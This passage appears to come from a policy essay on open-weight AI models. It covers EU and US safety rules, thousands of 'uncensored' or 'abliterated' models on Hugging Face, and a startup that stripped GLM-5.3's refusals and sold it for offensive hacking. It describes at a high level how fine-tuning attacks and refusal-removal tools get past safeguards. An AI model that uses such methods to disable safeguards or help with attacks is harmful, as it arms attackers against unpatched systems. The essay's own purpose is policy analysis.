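Measure 5.1 of the chapter requires safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. Developers must take their release strategy into account, so a safeguard that suffices for a model on a company's own servers may not suffice for open weights. Appendix 3 requires evaluators testing what a model can do to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out its abilities, which can include fine-tuning. They must at least match what the relevant malicious users could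 achieve.

Neither provision specifies which attacks a test must cover, how many runs it needs or how large a budget the attacker should have. A developer could run one LoRA attack with one random seed and argue that its safeguard is robust enough. The EU's AI Office could object that this falls short of the state of the art, since TamperBench alone includes nine kinds of tampering. But researchers haven't agreed on what a sufficient test contains, so the outcome would depend on the regulator's judgement.

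The Code's reach is also limited. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs say they assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. Companies may also show by other means that they comply with the law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, including the power to request information, access models and order recalls. A recall can stop a company from distributing an open-weight model but can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

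In the United States, NIST's guidelines are voluntary. The second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in January 2025, advises developers to measure misuse risk before deployment and consider how people might get around a model's safeguards. Like the European Code, the draft doesn't specify a minimum range of attacks to test.

In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks before major developers release new models. The framework doesn't cover open-source models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes this exclusion and adds that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards.

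### How common stripped models are

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The labels were "uncensored", "heretic" (the name of a tool that removes refusals) and "abliterated" (a common term for a model with its refusals edited out). The count relies on uploaders' labels, includes different versions of the same model, and doesn't measure how many people use the models or what they use them for. But it does show that someone who wants a model without safeguards seldom needs to make one.

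Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners tested the model, then published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By the end of the month, a startup called Abliteration had launched a commercial version edited to remove the model's refusals. The startup advertised it for uses including offensive hacking and said the edit had preserved the model's reasoning and programming abilities.

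Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. Stokel-Walker reports that the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in separate tests it complied with every harmful request after the researchers had removed its safeguards. Anyone assessing GLM-5.3 before release would have learned more from testing it without safeguards than from observing which requests it refused with them in place.

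Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 labelled for offensive hacking, but left online another version with its safeguards removed, which the same uploader says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The account also offers an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the ordinary version had already attempted every hacking task AISI gave it. A hosting site can make such models harder to find, but a ban on models designed for attacks doesn't clearly apply to one that answers every kind of request.

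### The case for releasing weights and the case for waiting

Thinking Machines argues that open weights let people outside a few large companies shape AI, and let others inspect and revise a developer's choices. Security researchers can also use capable models to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. This is the best argument for open models in cybersecurity, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. But attackers can use the same model against the many systems that nobody has repaired, and the company accepts that the balance between these uses is uncertain.

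Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the Heretic tool, says that most of the demand for models without safeguards comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says these models help security professionals investigate flaws, but he sees an obvious risk in giving them to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

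The argument for withholding a model's weights is mainly that the developer loses control of them after release, as Hadley (2026) describes in an article on terrorism. If a pre-release test missed something, only the developer of a closed model can still correct the mistake.

Developers can release a model in stages, first offering it through a monitored service and giving trusted security researchers early access, then publishing the weights later if the evidence supports it. The EU's Code lists phased access as an example of a safety mitigation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Thinking Machines also favours staged release, provided the stages move fast enough for defenders to benefit while the model is still relevant.

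Releasing a model first as a monitored service shows how customers use it with its safeguards in place, but reveals little about what it could do with them removed. To test that, developers would still have to fine-tune the model for harm themselves, or let outside testers do it, before publishing the weights. Delaying publication holds back researchers and defenders, but a developer can end the delay at any time and cannot recall the weights once they are published.
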